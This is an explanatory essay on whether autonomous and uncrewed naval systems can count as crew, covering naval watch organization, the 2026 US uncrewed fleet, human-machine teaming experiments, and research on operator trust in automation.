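# Can autonomous systems be treated as crew? Trust, attachment and command at sea

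## Crews and autonomous systems in today's navies

A ship's crew is the people who operate it, each with assigned duties, under one commander and a common discipline. Navies now send autonomous systems to sea alongside crews. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses among actions by itself, within limits that people have set. Some are uncrewed vessels, while others are programs inside crewed warships that help to keep watch or direct weapons. These systems are now sometimes described in terms of teamwork. Leidos, an American defense contractor, says its vessel Sea Hunter demonstrated "manned-unmanned teaming" in a 2026 exercise, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026). Crew membership involves much more than doing a job well, and whether a machine can belong to a crew in more than this loose sense depends on what else membership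 requires.

### What belonging to a crew involves

Navies organize a crew by post. *Seamanship*, an old US Navy manual on the ibiblio archive, describes a ship's complement grouped into divisions and crews by battle station, with sailors sleeping and cleaning near where they would fight. Daily work is organized into watches, recurring periods during which one person, the watchstander, holds specific responsibilities at a post. That post might be the bridge or the combat information center, the room where sensor data is combined and officers direct weapons. Watchstanders stay until properly relieved and are accountable for what happens until then.

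The commanding officer has authority over everyone aboard and delegates parts of it, the largest to the officer of the deck. According to the Navy training text *The Officer Of The Deck*, the commanding officer puts this watch officer in charge of the ship, and the officer reports directly to the commanding officer for its safe navigation. Under the watch rules of a University of Washington research ship (a civilian vessel, though naval custom is similar), the officer of the watch stays in charge when the master arrives on the bridge, unless the master specifically relieves them, so there is always an identifiable person in charge of the ship.

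Sailors have to qualify for these posts, and other people judge whether they do. An officer giving advice through the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, wants both the captain and the executive officer (the second in command) on the boards that examine watch officers for the combat information center. The officer would also give sharp junior officers complex jobs early, such as taking the ship out of harbor or refueling under way, because experienced people will be there to back them up.

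Common discipline means that one body of rules binds everyone. Under the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3120.32D* (2012), the instruction that sets out how Navy units organize themselves, sailors who break its regulations risk punishment under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces. Its definition of organization includes identifying the "responsibility, authority and accountability of individuals". The law of the sea also includes a crew under military discipline in its definition of a warship. People can switch off or scrap a machine, but they cannot punish it, at least in any way that would deter the next one.

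Crew members must obey their superiors, but they must also speak up when they see a superior making a mistake. American sailors call this forceful backup. The U.S. Navy's *Core Attributes*, a statement of professional values, commits the service to a "questioning attitude" and to listening to its most junior people. If a lookout spots a fishing boat that the officer of the deck has missed, the lookout reports it, and reports it again if the ship does not turn. Machines already do a limited version of this, such as a collision alarm that sounds when the predicted distance to another ship falls below a set limit. The lookout's objection also draws on an idea of what the officer is trying to do and why the present course will not achieve it.

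### Automatic, autonomous and uncrewed

Arguments about machines as crew tend to mix up three kinds of machine. The oldest kind is automation aboard a crewed warship. An autopilot holds a heading, and the Phalanx gun, which many warships carry as a last defense against missiles, can search, track and fire without a person pulling a trigger. The crew is aboard with these machines and can repair them or turn them off.

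An uncrewed vessel (the US Navy writes "unmanned") is a ship, boat or underwater vehicle with nobody aboard, so any help has to come over a radio link or from a ship that may be hours away. Software agents that advise or plan have no vessel of their own and don't fire weapons. Such an agent might propose a search pattern or rank radar contacts by threat, and a watchstander then decides what to do. Much of the danger comes from how the watchstander responds to the advice.

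An automatic machine carries out a fixed response. A simple autopilot, for example, always applies the same rudder for the same compass error. An autonomous machine is given a goal and some limits, and selects the actions itself. According to Leidos's account in ExecutiveBiz, Sea Hunter's sister vessel, Seahawk, can avoid collisions, steer around areas its operators have marked as off limits, and switch to another communications path if the main link fails. In testing it also reached its waypoints without GPS. People chose the waypoints and the off-limits areas, and Seahawk worked out the route between waypoints.

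The line between automatic and autonomous systems is blurry, since a long enough list of fixed responses starts to look like choice, and most vessels contain some of both. Greater autonomy does not necessarily mean greater danger, since Phalanx can kill people but is less autonomous than Seahawk.

A vessel can be uncrewed without being autonomous if someone steers it by remote control. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* describes the old pattern as one uncrewed system with many joysticks and many operators, and notes that every operator aboard a warship needs a bunk and food. The Navy is interested in autonomy partly because it could reduce the number of operators aboard. In a demonstration that the Joint Staff organized, one operator directed three Devil Ray boats as they swarmed a target. The operator was either "in the loop", which usually means approving each important action,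 or "on the loop", which means watching and stepping in when necessary.

### The fleet in late 2026

In August 2025, the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025) fact sheet described Sea Hunter and Seahawk as prototypes for research and experimentation. In January 2026, Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the Navy's surface development group, announced that the two "will no longer be experimental vessels", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Seahawk moved to the operational fleet on April 14, according to *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026), an article on the Spanish news site OKDIARIO.

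It then sailed with the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that no carrier group had previously deployed with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on another ship. The article gives October 8 as the departure date, but The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) says the carrier left San Diego for the Middle East in late September. NDTV's *3 US Aircraft Carriers Operating In Middle East* (2026) reports that the carrier was operating there by November 16.

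The 145-ton Seahawk's role in the group is less clear. Announcing the deployment on October 14, Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao invited the audience to "imagine having more guns out there". But Seahawk's builder delivered it in 2021 without weapons, equipped for surveillance and with a sonar for tracking submarines. When Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* appeared, the Navy had not disclosed the vessel's name or payload. Leidos and an unnamed source identified it as Seahawk. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, described a more modest role for such a vessel to Stars and Stripes (2026), as a forward sensor comparable to a helicopter that can stay out longer.

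The Corsair, a smaller uncrewed boat built by Saronic Technologies, is 24 feet long and carries about 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles. On June 8–9, 2026, during the American war with Iran, a Corsair under the Navy's Task Force 59 found and picked up two Army helicopter crew members who had gone down in the Gulf of Oman. On July 12–13, three Corsairs made one-way attacks on a submarine and ship-maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, where they struck a midget submarine hanging beside the pier. ExecutiveGov (2026) gives these dates and reports that US Central Command confirmed the attack as the first American combat use of uncrewed surface vessels. About five weeks after one Corsair rescued two people, commanders used up three others like torpedoes, on a mission that no American captain would order a crew to carry out.

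The Navy also wanted a larger vessel, one that could carry 25 metric tons of payload for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate seas. On May 29 the U.S. Navy (2026) named seven companies whose medium vessels would go through trials at sea. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms* reports that the boats had to perceive their surroundings, follow the international collision rules by themselves and complete a long mission. The mission lasted roughly 26 hours and covered more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. A crewed ship on four-hour watches would have changed its bridge team six times in that period. The minimum distance works out to an average of about 14 knots, below the 25 the Navy wanted, so the run is better evidence of independence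 than of speed.

*US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Military Times, 2026) reported that on September 29 the Navy ordered 30 vessels at about $40 million apiece, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic. Leidos, PacMar Technologies and Sea Machines each received $15 million for completing the trials. Reports conflict on the seventh company, Birdon. Military Times reported that it completed the testing, but The Vanguard USA, citing USNI News, reported that it did not meet the requirements.

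Completing a long voyage shows that an autonomous vessel's engineering works. In *Prototype Warfare* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), Josh Richards argues that commanders will learn other things, such as how to use the vessel when communications degrade, only by repeatedly operating it alongside destroyers and Marines.

Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*, reported that the Navy plans three divisions of uncrewed vessels, each with its own commander, and a new career path for officers who specialize in them. Stassis (2026), in *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific*, reported that Miller expects squadrons stationed overseas to operate and maintain the vessels, with contractors doing the heavier maintenance.

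The Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan of May 2026 was the first to include uncrewed vessels in its projections of the fleet.

| | Crewed | Uncrewed |
|---|---|---|
| Funding request for fiscal year 2027 | 34 | 5 |
| Funding request over five years | 122 | 63 |
| Fleet planned for 2031 | 299 warships, 68 auxiliaries | 83 |

The 63 consist of 47 medium surface vessels and 16 underwater vehicles, according to figures in Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026). The 83 would make up about 18 percent of a 450-vessel fleet. That count must leave out most small boats, since Miller says the Navy went from having four of them to hundreds during 2025.

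Spending looks more lopsided. Matthew Shortal of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, told a congressional commission that the split was reportedly 96 percent crewed to 4 percent uncrewed, and said the Navy should start canceling crewed programs, according to Military Times. But Admiral Jim Kilby, then the Navy's second-ranking officer, had earlier called uncrewed systems a multiplier for traditional vessels and "not a replacement" in The Washington Times (2025). *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says the Navy plans a hybrid fleet, which would let it move away from the closely knit battle groups it has used since the Second World War.

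Ukraine has gone furthest in using robots in battle. Rear Admiral Doug Sasse, the US Navy's assessment chief, called its sinking of much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet "case alpha" for new uses of robots. But Defense One's *Why the US can't copy Ukraine's robot navy* (2026) reports that Sasse doubts the method would work in the vast and well-observed Pacific. Britain is at an earlier stage. OKDIARIO reports that a 12-meter British uncrewed submarine has fired an American heavyweight torpedo. Two companies have also proposed uncrewed submarine hunters for the end of the decade, but Shephard reports that the Royal Navy has not yet set a requirement or a timeline for them.

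### Work, trust, value and command

The question of whether a machine can be crew combines four separate questions. Can it do a crew member's work? Can officers trust it as they would a crew member? Should they value it like one? And can it hold a place under command, where someone gives it authority and someone answers for the result?

An autonomous system can count as crew in one sense without counting in others. The Corsair in the Gulf of Oman did a rescue crew's work, but that did not make Corsairs too valuable to lose. Navy leaders buy uncrewed vessels largely because they can accept losing them. When the Navy ordered the 30 medium vessels, the Chief of Naval Operations said they can be "placed at risk without placing Sailors at unnecessary risk". *Marine Colonel Who Led Mideast Combat Deployment Wants His Own Drone Boats* (Altman, 2026) quotes a blunter version: "If the first thing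 you're putting through the breach isn't a robot, something's wrong."

The military calls a system attritable if it is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it to complete a mission. At $40 million, a medium vessel is cheap only compared with a ship like a destroyer, which costs $2.5 billion according to MarineLink.

"I trust it" can mean several things when said of a machine. Here, trust is the attitude that another agent will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Suppose a destroyer captain sends Seahawk ahead at night, beyond radar range, and expects it to give way to a tanker. That expectation is trust, because the captain cannot check whether it does and will have to explain any collision.

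Relying on a machine means letting it do something or following its advice. An officer of the deck with nobody to spare may rely on an autopilot to steer despite having very little trust in it because it has malfunctioned all week. Conversely, a captain may trust a collision-avoidance system completely and still post a lookout because the rules require one.

Attachment is an emotional bond that makes the loss of a particular machine distressing. An operator who had run one Corsair since the spring might be upset to see that boat loaded with explosives for Bandar Abbas when an identical one lay next to it at the pier. Concern for the mission or the budget would not explain the reaction, since the other boat could do the same job at the same cost.

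Loyalty is a readiness to accept trouble or risk for another party because of a shared bond or membership. MarineLink connects the June rescue with the imperative to "leave no one behind", which is a form of loyalty because commanders went to trouble for two soldiers who were their own. The Corsair was at risk, but the people who sent it were the ones willing to take that risk. Loyalty does not require attachment, since sailors will go into a flooding compartment for a shipmate they have never liked.

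## How machines have performed in crew positions

Whether a machine can do a crew member's work is the easiest of the four questions to test. Researchers can replace one member of a small crew with software and compare the crew's results with those of an all-human one. They have run many experiments of roughly this kind, though most used teams very unlike a ship's crew.

### Kinds of human-machine team

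A human-machine team consists of people and machines whose work toward a shared goal depends on one another's. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers reporting experiments on such teams, using categories that psychologists had worked out for human teams. They describe a team by six characteristics:

- **Interdependence** is the way members' work depends on each other's. In pooled work, each member contributes separately. In sequential work, one member has to finish before another can start. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members, and intensive work involves everyone at once.
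- **Roles** are functional if the members have different specialties, and divisional if any member could do any part of the job.
- **Leadership** can belong to one designated member, rotate, be spread over several members at once, or come from a manager outside the team.
- **Communication** can run through one central member (hub-and-wheel), up and down a hierarchy (chain), or freely among everyone (star).
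- **Physical distribution** is whether the members work side by side, far apart, or some of each.
- **Life span** is ad hoc for a team that forms to deal with one event, and long term for a team that stays together.

Three naval cases fit these categories roughly as follows.

| | Bridge watch | Weapons decision aid | Uncrewed vessel following a strike group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Intensive: lookout, helmsman and officer of the deck work at the same time | Sequential: software ranks the threats, then a watchstander decides | Mostly pooled: the vessel searches its own patch of sea and reports |
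| Roles | Functional: a helmsman is not qualified to take charge of the ship | Functional: only the watchstander may decide | Functional: the vessel scouts, and crewed ships do most of the rest |
| Leadership | Designated: the officer of the deck | Designated: the watchstander | External: a commander aboard another ship |
| Communication | Hub-and-wheel, through the officer of the deck | Chain, up to the watchstander | Chain, through a control station |
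| Physical distribution | Together | Together | Apart |
| Life span | Long term | Long term | Long term |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, if the vessel finds targets for a destroyer's missiles, the work becomes sequential rather than pooled, and a commander who counts the whole strike group as one team is no longer an outside manager. But Hughes and Habli found no experiments on pooled work or on teams with an outside manager, so the uncrewed vessel has no close match in this research.

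Most of the experiments fall into five types. The largest, with 18 studies, is the "AI assistant", in which a program advises one person, who decides. A weapons decision aid is an example of this type. In another 11 studies, three or more team members do different jobs at the same time. This is closer to a bridge watch, except that the members share the leadership. In six studies, a person directs a machine that can do or see something the person cannot, such as a drone searching for hostages. In the remaining two types, which total seven studies, people and machines have interchangeable roles, usually in video games or quizzes.

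Hughes and Habli warn that a finding about one type may not hold for another. They also doubt that the assistants are more than tools, since the person could do the whole task alone. They calculate that 25 of the 54 studies in their sample would drop out if a team had to include machines that have distinct abilities and that people see as teammates. Whether a machine should ever be called a "teammate" is a separate dispute. Their sorting has some weak points. One person did all the coding, and they left out physical distribution and life span because it was hard to say where a program is or how long a laboratory team would have lasted.

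Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, found similar confusion in the 86 papers they read in full. About half of the studies of one person with one AI used the language of teams or collaboration. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This matters on a warship because if a recommendation appears on only one watchstander's screen, nobody else can notice that it is wrong and speak up.

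### The synthetic pilot

The most useful experiments for judging a machine in a crew position took place in Arizona, with a simulated reconnaissance drone. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the work, which the US Office of Naval Research sponsored. Each drone had a crew of three. The navigator planned the route, the pilot controlled heading, altitude and airspeed, and the photographer ran the camera. They communicated by typed messages.

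To get a good photograph, the team had to complete three exchanges in order. The navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and the photographer agreed on an altitude and speed that suited the camera, and the photographer then told the other two whether the picture had come out. A late message could make the team miss the picture.

The US Air Force's research laboratory built a program to serve as a pilot. It used ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought, and had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Judged on flying alone, the program was ready to join a crew. In 120 practice runs with simple software partners, it scored 889 as a pilot, while human pilots averaged 767.

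Thirty teams then flew five 40-minute missions each. Ten teams had the synthetic pilot, and ten had a volunteer pilot who was as new to the task as the other two members. In the last ten, an experimenter flew the drone, following a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. Teams began each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for alarms, missed targets and taking good photographs too slowly.

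| Pilot | Mean team score | Trend over the missions |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 397.6 | Improved |
| Synthetic | 293.1 | Declined |
| Novice | 248.6 | No significant change |

The synthetic pilot did about as well as a novice. Its lead over the novices could easily be chance (p = 0.178, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about 18 percent of the time if the two kinds of team were equally good). McNeese, Demir and colleagues later published the three-way comparison as a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018).

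Even "as well as a beginner" is somewhat generous. In four of the ten teams' 50 missions, the synthetic pilot stopped interacting with its teammates, although they were sending it well-formed messages on time. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores from those missions as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates, which makes sense for studying teamwork when the software is running. But a captain would certainly hold it against a watchstander who stopped responding in one watch out of twelve.

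The people also had to adapt to the program. It had trouble interpreting their varied phrasing, so the researchers gave them message templates. Current language models no longer have this problem because they can easily process free-form and misspelled text.

The program's passivity is more relevant today. Researchers call asking for information "pulling" and offering it before anyone asks "pushing". A good pilot, for example, might tell the photographer "I am at 2500 feet now" unprompted. In an earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues, all-human teams gave such updates more often as they gained experience. The synthetic pilot was poor at pushing information, and its teams pulled more than they pushed.

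The pilot's individual score, for things like alarms and straying off course, was also lower than the novices', even though the same program had beaten the human average during practice. The lower score is most likely due to the change of partners, since the program had practiced with predictable software and its flying now depended on messages from two people who were learning their own jobs.

The experimenters also gave the teams obstacles, such as a communications failure or a new target in the middle of a mission. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, an analysis of how the teams adapted, found that teams with an experimenter as pilot overcame more of these obstacles than the synthetic teams, which changed their way of working less as conditions changed. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research relevant to crews who run ships remotely, attributes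 such results to the machines' failure to anticipate and coordinate. That can't fully explain the results, because people also have to learn to anticipate what a teammate will need, and teams with a novice human pilot did no better against the obstacles than the synthetic teams.

The gap between the experimenter and the novices was 149 points, more than three times the gap between the program and the novices. Knowing how to coordinate seems to have mattered more than being human, but the experimenters were also better at flying the drone, which may explain part of the larger gap.

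In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied a newer machine with almost the opposite fault, an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent worked in the teams' chats and documents, and it could file software bugs or schedule meetings without being asked. It had plenty of initiative, but it disrupted people because it kept missing each team's unwritten rules. Some of the researchers had built the agent, although a separate group ran the 17 interviews. Users felt that the agent should earn its autonomy in stages, as junior officers do.

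### Calling the machine a teammate

Cooke and colleagues also tested what happens when people merely believe that a machine holds the post. All 20 teams had a human pilot in another room. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in half of the teams that the pilot was a person at another site, and those in the other half that it was a computer. The average scores were almost identical, at 259.4 and 256.1.

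The belief did affect how people felt about the pilot. Those who had been told the pilot was a computer rated it more highly as a team member, were keener to work with it again, and reported a lower workload by the last mission. They also made more suggestions, 696 against 511. Cooke and colleagues took this as a sign that people want more control over a machine, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Cooke and Myers (2013) had reported early on, in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, that people ignored the supposed computer and were curt with it. The final counts don't support the claim that people ignored it, since both groups sent about the same number of messages.

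It is hard to know how many people believed the pilot was synthetic. When asked afterward, 90 percent of those on the "synthetic" teams said they had suspected the pilot was human, though the question was fairly leading.

*Team Structure and Team Building Improve Human–Machine Teaming With Autonomous Agents* (Walliser et al., 2019) reports two experiments in which people worked with a human or software partner. In the first, people were to regard the partner as either a teammate or a tool. Regarding it as a teammate improved their feelings and behavior toward it but not performance. In the second, people first set goals with their partner and clarified who would do what, which improved performance with both human and software partners. A navy that wants better results from a machine should therefore worry less about what to call it and spend its time settling duties, as a ship's watch bill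 does for sailors.

Few experiments have put a machine in a crew post. Many more have tested the simpler question of whether a person and an AI do better together than apart. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 of them. On average, the combination did a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something went better. The combination did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

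This result is awkward for weapons decision aids because as the software improves, the watchstander's corrections become more likely to make the outcome worse. However, the experiments all date from before mid-2023, and most involved ordinary tasks in which nobody was trying to deceive the software, as an enemy would. Apart from accuracy, navies also keep a person in the decision because somebody has to answer for it.

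### Naval trials

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has tested programs in several posts at once. Its Intelligent Ship project linked them to one another and to human operators in a simulated warship. Tate and Colin Cooke (not the Nancy Cooke of the drone experiments) review the project's three phases in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*. One program navigated, another managed the engines, and a third predicted what the ship could still do after damage. When programs recommended different courses of action, another program arbitrated. Military advisers served as the human operators.

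Once connected, the programs had uses that their developers had not planned. For instance, the other programs could use the damage program's forecasts to identify which of their proposals the ship could no longer carry out. The navigation program could weigh the safest course against one that gave a weapon a clear line of sight, within the power the engines could supply. Officers on a crewed ship settle such conflicts by talking to each other.

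The advisers sometimes could not tell whether a program had no recommendation or was still working on one, which damaged their trust and their grasp of the situation. A sailor in the same position would say "wait" or "I don't know". The synthetic pilot had the same problem, though different people built it for a different purpose. Tate and Cooke suggest adding a manager program to share out tasks, coordinate the members and keep people informed. These duties sound much like an executive officer's.

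They also expect machines to change the posts themselves. Existing tools tend to replace one operator, such as the person who compiles the picture of nearby aircraft. In the project's last phase, the designers started from the tasks of air defense and planned a new team of people and programs, ignoring the Royal Navy's present ranks and roles. If navies follow this approach, it may become less useful to ask whether a machine can fill a sailor's post, because the post will have changed.

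Tate and Cooke point out that a ship spends years at sea but very rarely meets a serious attack, so software that learns from a ship's records has few examples of the situations that matter most. People have the same problem, and navies use exercises to make up for it. Software has the advantage that a program could learn from every ship in a class, even retired ones.

The project did not establish how well this would work at sea, because it did not use realistic data and its tests with operators were mostly qualitative. Tate and Cooke also stress that they were not trying to show that a ship could sail with fewer people, although they think smaller crews should become possible as the technology matures.

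Rolls-Royce's Artificial Chief Engineer, a program that managed the engines, comes closest to filling a named officer's post. Mansor's *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* describes how it performed on a simulated 8,000-ton destroyer with a gas turbine and four diesel generators. The program chose which engines to run based on the mission's priorities and the condition of the machinery. The developers gave it three settings. In one, it acted at once and told the operator what it had done. In another, it waited for a set time so that the operator could veto the decision. In the third, it acted only after the operator approved.

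The naval advisers were happiest when the system acted by itself. They found its decisions mostly logical and its display clear. The display was nearly the same in all three settings, but when the advisers had to veto or approve decisions, they complained that it gave them too little information and was hard to read quickly. Mansor suggests that people may scrutinize a decision more closely when they have to authorize it. A display can therefore satisfy operators who only need to be informed but be inadequate for those who have to decide. Other research has tested more carefully how much of its reasoning a machine should show.

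Mansor works for the company that makes the program and had too few advisers to draw statistical conclusions. Episodes averaged about 15 minutes, which is long enough to judge a display but gives little evidence of whether an operator would still be paying attention at the end of a quiet night watch.

More modestly, American naval researchers have tried having software play crew members in training. The tactical coordinator of a P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines, is the officer who runs the tactical side of a mission and has to talk constantly with the rest of the crew. In the simulator, one instructor may have to play all of those people for as many as three trainees at once, often in different scenarios, while also running the exercises and giving feedback. *The Application of Automation Systems for Training* (Anania, Killilea and Atkinson, 2018) describes a plan to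 have speaking programs play most of these parts, including the pilots and the sensor operators.

At the time, the prototype's speech recognition had not reached the desired accuracy of 90 percent. When an exchange goes wrong, the instructor may not know whether the trainee or the software made the mistake, which makes the trainee hard to grade. Speech recognition is now far better, but the 2018 account describes only plans and prototypes, so it can't show whether officers trained with simulated crewmates do better in a real aircraft.

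Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020) later placed more of the responsibility on people in *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*. Members of human teams develop a shared understanding of who does what and use it to predict each other's needs. The researchers doubted that the machines of the time could take part in this, so sailors would have to learn how a given machine communicates and where to find information that a human colleague would have volunteered.

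### The work that is hardest to replace

All of these trials tested work that involves taking in information and giving advice or orders. The Artificial Chief Engineer, for example, can decide which generator to run but can't replace a leaking fuel pump. Sailors also spend much of their day on maintenance, cleaning and drills, and they may have to fight a fire after the ship is hit.

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, argue that a highly automated warship would need people most after battle damage, when it would be least able to use them. Suppose a missile hit knocks out an automated system and an operator has to take over. The situation is probably complicated, or the machine would have handled it. The operator hasn't been following it, has had little practice at a job the machine normally does, and may be covering the post as a secondary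 duty. They therefore advise designers to avoid, where possible, arrangements in which the machine is in control and a person stands by to take over. That would rule out automating two posts and having one operator watch over both, which is an obvious way to shrink a crew.

Frizell and Weir base this argument on accident-prone driving aids in cars and on general knowledge of human limits, and they did not test it aboard a ship. They also rely on a 1951 list of what people do better than machines, which they consider broadly true even now. Parts of the list are outdated, such as the claim that people are better at storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant facts. The claim that people are better at improvising holds up best for physical work in a damaged compartment, where someone may have to plug a hole with whatever is at hand.

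Between 2003 and 2012, the US Navy cut ship crews under an initiative called optimal manning. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that the ships' operating costs and maintenance backlogs rose during those years and kept rising afterward for most classes of ship. Longer deployments were partly responsible, so the smaller crews don't account for all of the increase.

The Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship that relies heavily on automation, is a more direct test. Its designers planned for a core crew of 40. The Navy added ten more sailors before USS Freedom deployed to Singapore in 2013, but GAO still found that the crew slept about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight, and that engineers slept even less. Automating a sailor's watch does not necessarily automate the repairs that the sailor does between watches.

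An uncrewed vessel avoids some of this work because it has no galley or berths. But a fault that an engineer could fix in ten minutes may end its mission. The Navy's 26-hour trials of its medium vessels were too short to show much about breakdowns on a voyage of several weeks. For a planned larger vessel, Congress required a harder test, in which the engines and generators must run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without maintenance or repair. Several engines have passed this test on land, where they were not exposed to salt water or waves. The Navy still expects sailors and contractors to maintain the medium vessels now on order.

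## How operators come to trust a machine

A destroyer captain who has read the results of the Navy's 26-hour trials may still refuse to send a medium uncrewed vessel ahead through a crowded strait at night. When people decide whether to trust a machine, they consider trial results, but also what colleagues tell them, how the machine has behaved recently, and how well they could do the job themselves. Psychologists learned much of this from experiments in which volunteers ran simulated factories. Fewer studies have followed people who supervise real machines.

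### What a machine does, how it works and what it is for

Much of the later research builds on Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that describes trust as an attitude shaped by a person's beliefs about a machine. Trust then shapes whether the person intends to use the machine, and they act on that intention unless something, such as a shortage of time, prevents them.

Lee and See group the beliefs under performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A captain deciding whether to trust Seahawk might ask how many tankers it has avoided (performance), how it predicts another ship's course (process), and whether its builder meant it for crowded waters (purpose).

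Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. A captain who knows only that a vessel has never hit anything will not know how to interpret its first near miss. Knowing also that its radar loses small wooden boats in heavy seas would let the captain keep trusting the vessel in calm weather.

Trust between people often starts with predictability and only later becomes faith, the belief that the other person will come through in new situations. With machines, the order can be reversed. In the experiments in Muir and Moray's (1996) *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators of a simulated plant first read a description of what the automation was for. They began with faith in it, and its predictability mattered to them only later. This could easily happen at sea, since sailors join a ship whose systems are already aboard and may read the manual before they see the machine work. But *Revisiting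 human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. Lee and See think trust follows whatever information people have at the time, in no fixed order.

People often decide how far to trust something by its reputation or by the kind of thing it seems to be, and seldom by calculation. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to an alarm that had given false warnings, but rumors that overstated its accuracy counteracted the effect. Feelings also affect trust. A boiler operator they quote used to judge the boiler by its sound, its smell and the color of its fire, and felt uneasy after computers moved the work to a control room. A marine engineer who looks after an uncrewed vessel from shore loses the same cues.

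### Disposition, situation and experience

Two captains with the same information about a vessel may trust it to different degrees. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) explains such differences to military readers using Hoff and Bashir's three types of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as how hard the task is and how busy the operator is. Learned trust comes from what the operator knows about the particular machine.

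Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which younger people trusted AI more than older people did. If this is a difference between generations, resistance in the armed forces should fade as older officers retire, but if people grow warier with age, commanders will always trust machines less than the sailors who operate them. In the same survey, 70 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, against 25 percent of Americans. However, Americans were the most positive group in another study they cite, on attitudes toward robots, so national comparisons may depend heavily on the questions asked. The first survey also took place before most people had used a capable chatbot.

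A trusting disposition does not necessarily make someone careless. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers noticed only 18.7 percent. Perhaps trusting people change their minds more readily, which would fit a finding mentioned by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) in *Understanding Is Key*, that the people most inclined to trust automation lost the most trust when it failed. Balfe and colleagues instead infer that less trusting people may judge imperfect automation better. There is too little evidence for a navy to choose its operators by disposition.

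### Trusting a shipmate and trusting a machine

Performance, process and purpose have rough equivalents in trust between people. According to Lee and See, people look for ability, integrity (keeping to acceptable principles) and benevolence (meaning the other person well) in one another. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes how Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed a questionnaire intended to measure trust in people, robots and even animals.

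The Multidimensional Measure of Trust is a questionnaire that began as 62 words and phrases to do with trustworthiness, such as "skilled" and "honest". Researchers asked people whether each was closer to trust in an agent's ability or to personal trust. They expected two groups of words but found four, which they labeled reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the 16 final items. The two right-hand columns below add examples of evidence a sailor could use to judge trustworthiness.

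| Dimension | Items | Evidence about a shipmate | Evidence about a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable, predictable, consistent, someone you can count on | Has turned up on time for every watch | Record of faults |
| Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Passed the qualification board | Results of trials |
| Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Owned up to a mistake that nobody else had noticed | Reports have proved accurate |
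| Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Follows the rules when nobody is checking | Has stayed within the limits that people set |

A sailor has good evidence about a machine for the top two rows, but in the lower two the evidence is about something else. Admitting a mistake is evidence of a shipmate's sincerity because the shipmate risks punishment, whereas a program risks nothing by logging its own error. An accurate log is a good reason to believe the next one, but that is another form of reliability. Similarly, a vessel that stays out of a forbidden area shows that its software works and that somebody drew the area sensibly.

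Lee and See find the same difficulty with purpose. Trust between people depends above all on loyalty, benevolence and shared values, and these require intentions, which in their view automation lacks. It does reflect the intentions of its designers. A watchstander who believes that a weapons aid will not endanger an airliner is therefore trusting the engineers who wrote it and the officers who approved it.

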